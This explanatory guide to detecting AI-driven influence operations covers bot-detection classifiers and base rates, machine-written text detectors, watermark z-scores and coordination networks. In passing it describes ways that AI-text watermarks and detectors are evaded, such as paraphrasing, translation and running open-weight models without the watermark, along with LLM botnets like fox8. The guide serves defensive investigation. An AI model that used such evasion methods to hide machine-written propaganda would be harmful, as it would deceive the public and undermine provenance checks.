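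Campaigns now regularly use video too, although it costs more than text. Meta found AI-generated video, including animations, advertisements and clips of invented people talking, in networks linked to Russia and Iran and in for-hire operations. One Russian network that targeted Armenia's June 2026 election kept its characters looking the same in videos as in their profile photos, which used to take considerable manual effort. Forensic analysis could still identify most of the generated video that Meta reviewed.

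Some operators may choose video to suit their audience. The Bangladeshi operator, who used a language model to write the script, was trying to reach villagers with limited literacy. Even a free written post would have been of little use to them.

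## Identifying automated accounts

AI companies and platforms found most of those campaigns through records that outsiders can't see. Outside investigators usually have only an account's public profile and posts. Researchers have spent more than a decade training software to use these to estimate whether an account is automated. The software does well on the accounts its builders test it on, but often does much worse on unfamiliar ones.

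### How a detector is built

To build a bot detector, a developer starts with accounts that someone has already labelled as bots or humans, and turns each account into a list of numbers called features. These usually describe the profile, the timing of posts, who follows whom, and the language of the posts. A program called a classifier learns which features go with which label, then gives each new account a score. Someone then chooses a threshold, the score above which an account counts as a bot. A lower threshold catches more bots but also wrongly flags more people.

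Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, built a bot detector from 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. The detector was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 300 decision trees. Katyal compared 24 features of an account's profile and history, such as posts per day and the share of digits in the username, with 12 features of its text, such as the number of hashtags.

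The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5. The profile and history features reached 0.977, the text features 0.830, and both together 0.981. Text was also easier to disguise. When Katyal edited the bots' posts to use links, hashtags and mentions about as often as humans do, the text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the other detector's barely changed.

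The comparison probably overstates how useful the profile features are. The text features came from only a biography and one post, and 46% of the humans had Twitter's verification badge, compared with about 1% of the bots. The badge is much weaker evidence that an account is human now that X sells it. The accounts are also old, since Katyal calculated their ages as of January 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT came out.

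### Botometer

The best-known detector is Botometer, formerly BotOrNot, from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. It combined more than 1,000 features into a score from 0 to 5, which many studies rescale to 0 to 1. Social scientists adopted it widely, and Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) wrote a tutorial for newcomers.

Botometer let its users choose the score above which an account counted as a bot, and their choices varied widely. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, list a Pew Research Center study that used 0.43 and a study of German parties' followers that used 0.76. Botometer's developers advised against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot.

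Botometer relied on fetching an account's recent posts from Twitter. In March 2023 the company's new owners sharply restricted access to its data, according to *THIS Was Twitter, and Now You Can Study it Too* (2025). The tool is now available as Botometer X, an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*. These scores don't help with accounts that someone opened, sold or hijacked after that. Users can also calculate new scores if they supply the data, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*.

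The data is expensive to collect. At the X prices given earlier, collecting 200 posts from each of 10,000 accounts costs $10,000. EU law lets some researchers request data from platforms, but according to NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter*, X rejected such a request from a Brazilian research group in October 2025 without explaining why.

### The base-rate problem

Katyal's detector had a recall of 89% and a precision of 93% when it used profile and history features. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the humans (its false-positive rate). Its precision was high mainly because nearly half the accounts were bots. The table shows the results of running a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on 1,000,000 accounts.

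| Share that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision | Share of all accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 135,000 | 42,500 | 76% | 17.8% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% | 9.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 5.9% |
| None | 0 | 50,000 | 0% | 5.0% |

For a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The last column of the table matters most for public claims that a certain share of a debate is bots. With this detector, a debate with no bots at all would produce the headline that one participant in twenty is fake. An analyst can correct for this:

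true share of bots = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If the detector flags 9.25% of accounts, the formula correctly estimates that 5% are bots. But it works only if the analyst knows the false-positive rate for the accounts being studied, which may differ from the rate in the builder's tests. If the rate for these accounts is 3%, the same flagged share implies that 7.2% are bots, and if it is 8%, only 1.5% are.

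Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite several well-known claims that relied on Botometer. The German study classed 9.9% of the parties' followers as bots, but with a false-positive rate near 10%, hardly any of the followers might have been bots. Another study attributed 19% of tweets about the 2016 American election to bots, and Pew attributed two-thirds of tweets linking to popular websites to automated accounts. Both figures are shares of tweets, so misclassifying a few people who tweet all day could distort them badly. Pew's figure is also weak evidence of manipulation, because many organisations openly automate links to their own articles.

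### The dispute over Botometer

To find out how often Botometer was wrong, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser ran it every day for three months in 2019 on 4,134 accounts already known to be human or automated. Most of these should have been easy to classify. They included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that mostly declared themselves as such, and accounts that Botometer's own developers had labelled.

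Botometer distinguished American politicians from bots well, with an AUC of 0.93, but distinguished German politicians from German-language bots less well, with an AUC of 0.76. When the data were resampled so that 15% of the accounts were bots, the share assumed for Twitter as a whole, precision averaged across thresholds was about 79% for the American comparison, 50% for all the accounts together and 27% for the German comparison. Picking accounts at random would have given 15%. The German result rests on only 27 bots, so the exact figure is uncertain. Scores also varied enough over time to move an account across a threshold.

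Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) manually checked accounts that Botometer had flagged. They said that "not a single one" of the accounts in the German study's list was a bot in any meaningful sense, and called the whole field "fundamentally flawed". Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) replied in detail in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Two of them, Yang and Menczer, helped develop Botometer, so they were defending their own work.

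According to the reply, Gallwitz and Kreil examined a different set of accounts from the one in the German study, inspected only 0.04% of it and ignored suspended accounts, which are more likely than most to have been bots. They also classified accounts as human when these posted news headlines automatically or copied tweets across through an app. Botometer's developers define a bot as any account that is wholly or partly automated, so they consider these detections correct. The same applies to the accounts of some politicians and Nobel laureates that Gallwitz and Kreil used as test cases, since staff often run such accounts with scheduling software.

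Botometer's developers make the stronger argument about method, but their defence also limits what a score can show. If a newspaper's headline feed counts as a correct detection, a high score is evidence of automation but not of deception.

Hays and colleagues (2023) showed that simple classifiers with as few as four features could do well on standard collections of labelled accounts. Cresci and colleagues also objected to this work, calling it unfair to compare a classifier fitted to one collection with a general-purpose tool. That may be so, but the finding is still a reason for caution about the collections. Bots in a labelled set often belong to one operator and share some quirk, and a classifier can score highly by learning that quirk. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) cites a benchmark study in which leading detectors, including Botometer,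 did worse on data unlike their training sets. There is little disagreement about checking a sample of the results by hand, which the developers themselves recommend.

### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found a network of language-model bots because some accounts were posting ChatGPT refusals by mistake. These refusals often contained the words "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 seemed to belong to people who were sharing or discussing ChatGPT's answers.

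Some of the bot-like accounts, however, kept linking to the same three dubious websites, including fox8.news. In all, 1,140 of the accounts had linked to at least one of the three, and they followed, reposted and replied to one another. They mostly promoted cryptocurrency, but accounts like these would also be useful to a propagandist. They posted a natural-looking mix of tweets, replies and reposts, along with selfies stolen from real people. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so a detector that treats age as a sign of authenticity would have been more likely to classify them as genuine.

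Botometer detected almost none of the ChatGPT-powered accounts that Yang and Menczer studied when its threshold was set at the midpoint of its scale. They attributed this to its having been trained on bots that predated ChatGPT, and added that even experts could not easily identify the accounts one at a time. The links between the accounts were much more revealing, which is why group-level methods are important.

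The pair also scored each account by running its tweets through OpenAI's detector for machine-written text and averaging the results. On the 1,140 bots and an equal number of humans, this method achieved an F1 of 0.84 (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). They then applied it to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. When they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the threshold. Without the hand check, the 41% could have been mistaken for the share of Twitter users who were AI bots.

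### Simulated bots and newer detectors

The fox8 accounts are, by definition, bots whose operator made mistakes. To get examples of more carefully run bots, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) made their own in *BotSim*. They collected the posts of 1,907 real users from six news forums on Reddit, then had GPT-4o mini run 1,000 bots that spread disinformation in a simulated copy of those forums. The bots had realistic posting statistics and chose which comments to answer. The team then trained and tested eleven established detection methods on the resulting dataset, BotSim-24, and on older collections of Twitter accounts. The table gives the accuracy of four of these methods.

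| Method | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on profile and activity figures | 97.0% | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Neural network that reads posts | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Language model (RoBERTa) with profile figures | 95.1% | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Graph neural network (BotRGCN) | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

The two methods that rely on the text of posts did little or no better than labeling every account in BotSim-24 as human, which would be right 66% of the time. Every method had also been trained on bots from the same simulation, an advantage an investigator facing a new network wouldn't have.

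The graph neural network, BotRGCN, did best. This kind of detector represents accounts as points linked by replies or follows, and repeatedly combines each account's features with those of its neighbours, so an account's score depends partly on the accounts it is linked to. BotRGCN also distinguishes between types of link. Its success on BotSim-24 owes a lot to a flaw in the simulation, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge. The human posts were recorded beforehand, so no human ever replied to a bot, and the missing replies made the bots easier to identify. When the team reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, accuracy at first declined. Real users do reply to bots, as they did in the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment, so 90% is probably too optimistic.

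*Are you in a Masquerade* (2023) reports a less discouraging earlier test, in which two older methods lost only 0.03 and 0.05 of F1 when tested on language-model bots. But those bots came from Chirper, a site with no human users, while the humans came from Twitter, so the methods may have been distinguishing the two sites rather than bots from humans.

Newer detectors use language models themselves. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to process each account's profile. A second network took in profile statistics, estimates of how machine-like the account's posts were, and a measure of how repetitive its behaviour was. To measure repetitiveness, the team wrote each account's history as a string of letters representing posts, reposts and replies, then compressed it like a computer file, since repetitive strings shrink more. TRACE-Bot classified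 98.5% of accounts correctly on the fox8 data and 97.5% on BotSim-24.

The team's own follow-up tests suggest that TRACE-Bot has not solved the problem, despite these results. The system scored 98.5% on fox8 and 99.0% on BotSim-24 with profile information alone, so the posts and behaviour added nothing. This is probably because the humans and bots in each dataset came from different places. In fox8, for instance, the humans came from four older research collections, and all the bots came from one network. TRACE-Bot may be very good at finding the rest of a network that an investigator has already partly uncovered, but its scores are weak evidence that it would find a new one.

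General-purpose chatbots often misclassify accounts. When Qiao and colleagues asked several language models to classify accounts from their posts, GPT-4 Turbo was right 39% of the time without examples and 71% with five. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) also note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to save such models for cases that simpler filters can't settle.

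### Sudden changes in behaviour

Another approach compares an account with its own past. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, wrote each account's history as a string in which T is a post, r a repost, p a reply and a dot a long pause. A parallel string recorded what the posts contained, such as links or hashtags. They cut the strings into segments and measured how far each segment differed from the ones before it. The most successful measure for spotting bots again relied on compression. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of segment *x*, and *xy* is the two segments joined together, then:

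distance = (*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

The distance is close to 0 if the new segment repeats the old one, because joining them adds almost nothing to the compressed size, and close to 1 if the two have nothing in common. The classifier receives only 20 numbers per account, which describe how often small, medium and large changes occur.

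Human accounts mostly changed a little from one segment to the next. Bots tended either to barely change, as a fixed script would, or to change abruptly, perhaps because someone had repurposed the account. The Russian troll account @TEN_GOP, for example, switched between varied, human-looking activity and repetitive bursts.

On a collection of 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans, the method reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for Botometer's fourth version, a respectable result given that it uses 20 features and Botometer uses more than 1,000. It also reached 0.94 on the fox8 accounts, which Botometer had missed, but only after training on other accounts from the same botnet. Across 32 past influence operations, its F1 averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.71 to 1, again after training on known members of each campaign.

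Checking for changes in behaviour is most promising for detecting hijacked, purchased or revived accounts, whose age and followers look genuine. It can't help with new accounts, because the team needed at least 20 posts to measure anything. It may also flag people whose lives have changed. If a resident posts only gardening photos for years and then writes forty angry comments about a stadium, their account looks a lot like one with a new owner.

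### Using a score and checking it by hand

A team of three investigators with 50,000 accounts to review can use account scores to decide which to examine first. A high score isn't enough evidence to call a named person a bot in public. A count of high scores also can't support a claim about the share of bots in a debate unless someone has measured the error rate on accounts from that debate.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), a study of accounts active in a protest, counted an account as a bot only if Botometer and at least one other model both flagged it, and labeled unclear cases "unknown". If two detectors like the one in the table made independent mistakes, they would both flag only 0.25% of humans. Precision at a 5% base rate would rise from 49% to about 94%, but recall would fall to 81%. The real gain is likely to be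 smaller, because detectors that learn from similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

A manual check begins with a written definition of a bot and a list of what counts as evidence, as Cresci and colleagues recommend. The investigator should then draw flagged accounts at random, because a sample of only the highest scores would reveal little about the rest. At least two people should label each account independently, preferably without seeing its score. They should read the account's history for contradictions, stray refusal messages, stolen photos and abrupt changes of subject or language, and note whether it openly declares any automation. The investigator should report accounts suspended since the data was collected as a separate group, because leaving them out or assuming they were human would bias the estimate.

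If 98 of 200 randomly chosen flagged accounts are bots, precision is 49%, give or take 7 percentage points. Estimating how many bots the detector missed is much harder because bots are rare among unflagged accounts. In the example with a 5% base rate, 5,000 bots remain among 907,500 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one.

People who check flagged accounts also make mistakes. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2017 test in which volunteers correctly identified fewer than 24% of sophisticated spam bots, and language models have since made the task harder. Checkers can often establish that an account belongs to a real person, for instance when a local newspaper has quoted its owner. They can seldom prove from a single account that it is automated, so they need the option to answer "can't tell", and the published results should include how often they chose it.

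## Identifying machine-written posts

When an account's profile and history leave an investigator unsure, its posts may still show whether a language model wrote them. Tests for this require only the text, which is often all an outsider can collect. They work fairly well on long articles but poorly on single posts, and even a correct result proves less about a campaign than many people assume.

### Three kinds of detection

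Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable because models mostly choose likely tokens, whereas people more often pick words that a model would rank low. The simplest detectors average the probability that a model gives each token. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes small changes to a text and checks whether they make it less probable. They usually do if a model wrote the text, because the original wording was already close to the most probable. Binoculars, from 2024, uses two related models. It compares how improbable the text is under one model with how improbable the other model's predictions are under that same model, which partly corrects for unusual subjects.

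Trained classifiers learn from texts labelled as human or machine-written, much as bot detectors learn from labelled accounts, and can pick up habits of phrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". Such habits vary between models and change with new versions, so a classifier needs regular retraining.

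Watermarks depend on the AI company's cooperation. As the model chooses each token, the company's software uses a secret key to favour some of the acceptable options. Readers can't see the resulting pattern, but anyone with the key can test for it.

### The watermark calculation

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the watermarking scheme that is easiest to follow. Before the model writes each token, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. This affects the choice of word when several would do, but the model will write "Obama" after "Barack" even if "Obama" is red. The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens.

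Someone writing without the watermark will also use green tokens, but only by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *g* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the number of tokens tested and *γ* (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. *γT* is the expected number of green tokens in unmarked text, and the square root is the standard deviation of the green-token count in such text. *z* is therefore the number of standard deviations by which *g* exceeds *γT*.

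If *γ* is 0.5 and 70% of a marked text's tokens are green, a 40-token post (about 30 words) has 28 green tokens, compared with the 20 expected by chance, so *z* is 8/√10, or about 2.5. A 400-token article has 280 green tokens, compared with the 200 expected by chance, so *z* is 80/10, or 8.

| Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | *z* | Unmarked texts that score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
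| 40 | 28 | 20 | 2.5 | about 0.6% |
| 80 | 56 | 40 | 3.6 | about 0.02% |
| 100 | 70 | 50 | 4.0 | about 0.003% |
| 400 | 280 | 200 | 8.0 | fewer than one in a thousand trillion |

A detector that flagged every 40-token post with a *z* of 2.5 or more would flag about 0.8% of human posts, or 8,000 in a million, by an exact count. The formula gives 0.6% because it relies on an approximation that is rough for short texts. The detector would also miss about 42% of watermarked posts. If 1% of all posts carried the watermark, more than half of the flagged posts would be unmarked.

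Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a stricter threshold of 4, which cuts false positives to about 3 in 100,000. But a 40-token post needs at least 33 green tokens to reach it, and only about one marked post in eighteen would have that many. For a given share of green tokens, *z* grows with the square root of the length, so doubling *z* takes four times as much text. At 200 tokens, marked posts easily reach the threshold of 4. In the team's own test, about 80% of tokens were green and the detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts.

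The formula assumes that each token is an independent draw, which isn't true of repeated text. The same pair of words always gets the same result, so a human campaigner who keeps repeating a slogan could get a high score by chance. Detectors can avoid this by counting each repeated phrase only once.

A watermark's error rate can also be higher than published, because a company uses the same key for everything. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that many published error rates are averages over all possible keys. If nine keys in ten never flagged human writing and the tenth flagged 10% of it, the average would be 1%, but a company that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag ten times as many texts as it advertised. When the team tested a reconstruction of OpenAI's watermark at an advertised rate of 1%, the average was about right, but some keys had much higher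 error rates. The detector for Google's SynthID-Text sets its threshold from a sample of human writing, and it exceeded the advertised rate with every key when the team tested it on Python code.

For watermarks whose error rate holds on average over keys, Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold. A company that wants to be 99.5% sure its key flags no more than 0.5% of human texts would flag only results with a probability below 0.0025%. In the example above, that requires a *z* of about 4.1 and a text of at least 103 tokens, which is longer than most posts.

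### Short texts without a watermark

Statistical detectors also add up evidence token by token, but they have less of it. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) tested three of these detectors on encyclopaedia entries, news and product reviews, and on imitations of them by two small open-weight models. The texts were cut to fixed lengths, with a separate threshold for each length so that each detector flagged about 5% of human texts. The table shows how much of the machine-written text two of the detectors caught.

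| Length | Average token probability | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 4% | 11% |
| 50 tokens | 10% | 22% |
| 100 tokens | 21% | 29% |
| 200 tokens | 36% | 59% |

On texts of 10 tokens, the simpler detector was less likely to flag machine-written text than human-written text. Janga and Zhan estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine-written texts. Its detection rate also depended heavily on which model generated the text. At 200 tokens, it caught 61% of the texts from one model and 12% of those from the other.

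Many tools apply one threshold to texts of every length, which can produce far more false positives. Scores based on only a few tokens vary more, so more human texts cross the line by chance. If human texts have the same average score at every length, then:

false-positive rate at length *n* = 1 − Φ(*z*₀ × √(*n*/*n*₀))

In this formula, *n*₀ is the text length used to set the threshold, *z*₀ is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the human average, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below *x*. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens has a *z*₀ of 2.33. At 50 tokens, the square root halves this to 1.16, so the detector flags 12% of human texts.

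Similarly, with Binoculars, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts flagged 29% of those with 10 tokens. The simpler detector flagged only 1% of them, probably because a model has little context for the first few words of any text and so assigns them all low probability. Short texts therefore don't always raise the false positive rate, and an investigator has to measure it at the length in question.

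Setting thresholds by length helps trained classifiers too. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) found that a classifier for Kazakh wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human texts at its default threshold. Adding shorter excerpts to its training data cut that to 13.2%, and length-specific thresholds cut it further to 1.3%. With those thresholds, the classifier still caught 67% of 50-word machine-written excerpts, though it caught only 46% and 61% of the output of two models built for Kazakh.

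Classifiers can identify very short machine-written texts if the texts are all of one kind. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98 for two classifiers trained and tested on 125-character extracts of scientific writing, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Comments about a stadium are much more varied, with jokes, typing errors and half-sentences.

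### Tests on social media posts

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test. The team collected 73,521 messages by real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. Two open-weight models then imitated each user, writing replies of about the same length at the same point in the thread. The team also removed obvious giveaways such as long dashes, unless the user habitually typed them.

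The table gives the AUC of three detectors on these messages by length, and on posts by the fox8 bots.

| Detector | Under 50 characters | 50–150 | Over 150 | fox8 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Classifier trained on an earlier set of social media posts | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Classifier trained on the team's imitations | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

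Training data affects a classifier's accuracy more than text length does. The classifier in the second row had an AUC of 0.97 on the collection it was trained on, where models had mostly reworded existing posts, but did little better than guessing on the real bots. The team's own classifier also lost much of its accuracy on them. Even 0.71 may overstate performance against a current campaign, since those bots date from 2023 and were caught only because they revealed themselves.

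Accuracy hardly differed between Reddit and Telegram. The team's best classifier had an AUC of at least 0.93 in 16 of the languages, but only 0.73 in Chinese. The larger of the two models was harder to detect, particularly for the classifier trained on the earlier posts, whose AUC dropped from 0.81 to 0.60. Posts were also harder to detect when the models could see examples of the user's past conversations. Models have improved a great deal since those two, so a classifier that nobody has retrained is probably even less accurate now.

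### Pooling an account's posts

Testing an account's posts together solves much of the problem of posts being short. Ten 40-token posts contain as much text as the 400-token article, so if 70% of their tokens are green, *z* is again 8. Pooling also helps classifiers. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each fox8 account's posts, one classifier's AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.99. Averaging 20 posts per account was enough to reach about 0.97.

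Pooling assumes the same model wrote all the posts. If an employee wrote half of Marta's posts by hand, the share of green tokens would fall to about 60% and *z* to 4. The investigator also has to choose the posts before seeing their scores, because the ten highest-scoring posts out of several hundred would make almost anyone look like a bot.

It also assumes that the detector's errors on different posts are unrelated. Chance errors cancel out over many posts, but a consistent bias doesn't. If a resident naturally writes like a language model, every extra post makes the detector more confident in wrongly classifying the resident's posts as machine-written.

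Accounts that post twice and disappear leave too little text to pool. An investigator could combine the posts of all sixty accounts that promote Marta if other evidence already links them. A high detector score would show that a model wrote much of the combined text, but not which accounts posted the model's text.

### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

People writing in a second language are particularly at risk of having their work wrongly flagged as machine-written. They tend to use common words and standard constructions, which statistical detectors rate as predictable. Janga and Zhan cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that several detectors tended to classify non-native English writing as machine-written. They also cite a 2026 test of 13 detectors on more than 135,000 pairs of documents. The share of human texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100% depending on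 the detector, and editing style distorted the results.

A single threshold can also wrongly flag some kinds of human writing far more often than others. In Janga and Zhan's tests, a threshold meant to flag 5% of 50-token human texts flagged 13.2% of encyclopaedia entries and 0.8% of news. An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a particular group of residents.

This bias is a particular problem when investigating foreign propaganda, because clumsy phrasing is also a traditional sign of a foreign operator. An immigrant who objects to the stadium in imperfect English could arouse suspicion on both counts. The two signs would look like independent evidence, although both arise because English is the writer's second language.

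### Where companies use watermarks

Several large AI companies now watermark text, largely because of EU rules. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024 (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). Anthropic applies a version of SynthID-Text worldwide to Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, and by 8 November it also listed two older models as marked (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*). In October OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT users in the EU. Business customers anywhere can turn it on for their own software, but it is off by default (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

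None of these is well suited to social media posts. The EU's code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. Fifty tweets generated at once would exceed that limit, but a single reply wouldn't. In OpenAI's tests on writing about psychology, the textGrain detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target of 1% false positives. Detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed, according to Rijo's article. Nemecek and colleagues note that paraphrasing and translation also weaken SynthID-Text considerably, though it mostly survives light editing.

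Investigators also need access to a detector. OpenAI limits access to its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic promised a public detection service in August, but Desyatirikov could not get access to it for an audit of Claude in September. Desyatirikov then tried to determine without the key whether Claude's text carried a watermark. A published test detected no watermark in ten attempts on a model that Anthropic said was marked. A redesigned test found a suggestive but inconclusive pattern, and an unmarked open-weight model later produced a pattern of similar size.

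Most watermarking arrangements do not cover open-weight models. The software that runs a model normally adds the watermark as it picks each token, so anyone who runs the model on their own machines can leave that step out. Researchers have also built watermarks into a model's weights, but an operator can choose a model without one. The most automated campaigns reported in 2026 are said to have used open-weight models, so the absence of a watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote a post.

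### What machine authorship proves

Even if a model wrote a post, the account may be genuine. Suppose a resident writes an objection to the stadium in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it. Claude chooses every English word, so the comment carries a full watermark, although the opinion and the account are genuine. Anthropic says that its watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Marta's posts carry no watermark if an employee writes them without a model.

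Genuine users post machine-written text often enough that finding it is only weak evidence that an account is fake. In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, 200 were fake. Suppose that 90% of the fake accounts and 20% of the genuine ones post machine-written text. A perfect detector of such text would flag 180 fake accounts and 1,960 genuine ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

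Figures from Reddit suggest that machine-written text doesn't cluster where propaganda is most likely. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) measured the share of machine-written text among comments and posts of at least 250 tokens in different communities. The highest share in the politics forum was 1.3%, in September 2023, compared with 7.7% in a men's fashion forum that July. These figures are old and exclude shorter texts, so they are a poor guide to how much of Reddit is machine-written today, but they show that people found ordinary uses for AI early.

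Accusations based on AI detectors are likely to become more common. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Substack, a newsletter platform, has built in a commercial AI detector and that LinkedIn is testing a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop". A propaganda campaign could accuse its critics of posting machine-written text, and a critic who had used a model to tidy up a comment would find the accusation hard to answer.

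Machine authorship is stronger evidence when it contradicts something the account has said, such as a claim to write every word unaided. It also matters more when accounts that claim to be unconnected post machine-written text with the same unusual arguments, which can suggest coordination. A positive watermark test also identifies the company whose model was involved. The watermark doesn't contain the customer's name, but the company's records may.

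## Finding coordinated accounts and naming the operator

If sixty accounts keep posting the same obscure links within a minute of each other, someone is probably directing them. Investigators can look for such patterns without first deciding which accounts are bots, which is useful because many coordinated accounts look human. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, found coordinated groups in five Twitter datasets. In two of the three datasets for which they had bot scores, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores.

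Public posts can show that accounts act together, but naming the operator usually takes other evidence, such as hosting records, payments, the operator's mistakes or an AI company's logs.

### Drawing a coordination network

Pacheco and colleagues assume that genuine users act fairly independently, so accounts that behave too much alike deserve a closer look. In outline, their procedure runs as follows:

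1. Choose a trace, meaning a behaviour that the suspected coordination would leave behind, such as links, hashtags, images, usernames, posting times or the meaning of posts.
2. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, and drop accounts with too few posts to judge.
3. Give popular items less weight, because two accounts that mention the same celebrity aren't suspicious.
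4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the ties between accounts that are too similar for chance to be a likely explanation.
6. Group the accounts that still have ties, then read their posts and profiles.

Giglietto and colleagues (2020) searched Facebook for groups of Pages that posted the same links within a short time. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the usual reasoning for this approach, which is that many accounts may share a link, but they are unlikely to do so within a set time limit again and again unless they are coordinated.

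The choice of trace limits which campaigns an investigator can find. Pacheco and colleagues searched for accounts that had used the same usernames and found six that passed around seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts seemed to be raising money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents. A search for shared links might have missed them, because accounts posing as opposite sides had good reason to post different links.

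### A worked example

Suppose an investigator has collected the links that 1,000 accounts posted while discussing the stadium. If each link counts once, the cosine similarity of accounts A and B is:

similarity = links in common / √(A's links × B's links)

Two accounts that each posted ten links score 8/√(10 × 10), or 0.8, if they have eight links in common, and 0.2 if they have only two in common.

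These scores can mislead, because the eight common links may be front-page stories that half the town posted. The usual remedy is to weight each link by its rarity:

weight = ln(*N*/*n*)

Here *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that posted the link. A link that 500 of the 1,000 accounts posted has a weight of 0.69, while one that five accounts posted has a weight of 5.30. The similarity formula stays the same, except that each link now counts as the square of its weight.

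| Accounts | Links in common | Each account's other links | Simple similarity | Weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 popular stories | 2 obscure pages | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| C and D | 2 obscure pages | 8 popular stories | 0.2 | 0.94 |

Weighting reverses the ranking, so C and D now look far more suspicious than A and B. But two pages are weak evidence, since C may just read D's posts. To guard against this in a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation, Pacheco and colleagues ignored accounts with fewer than ten retweets.

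### Coincidences among half a million pairs

A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2). If only one pair of independent users in 10,000 looked suspiciously similar by coincidence, the network would contain about 50 false ties. With 10,000 accounts, it would contain about 5,000. To keep the risk of even one false tie among 1,000 accounts below one in twenty, the investigator would have to accept only similarities that occur by chance in about one pair in ten million.

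Groups are much better evidence of coordination than pairs. If 50 false ties fell at random among 1,000 accounts, about five accounts would have ties to two others. A group of three accounts all tied to each other would appear in only about one such dataset in 6,000. If all sixty accounts that repost Marta were similar enough to count as tied to each other, they would have 1,770 ties, which random coincidence can't explain. A shared cause might, though, because a breaking news story can lead hundreds of strangers to post the same link.

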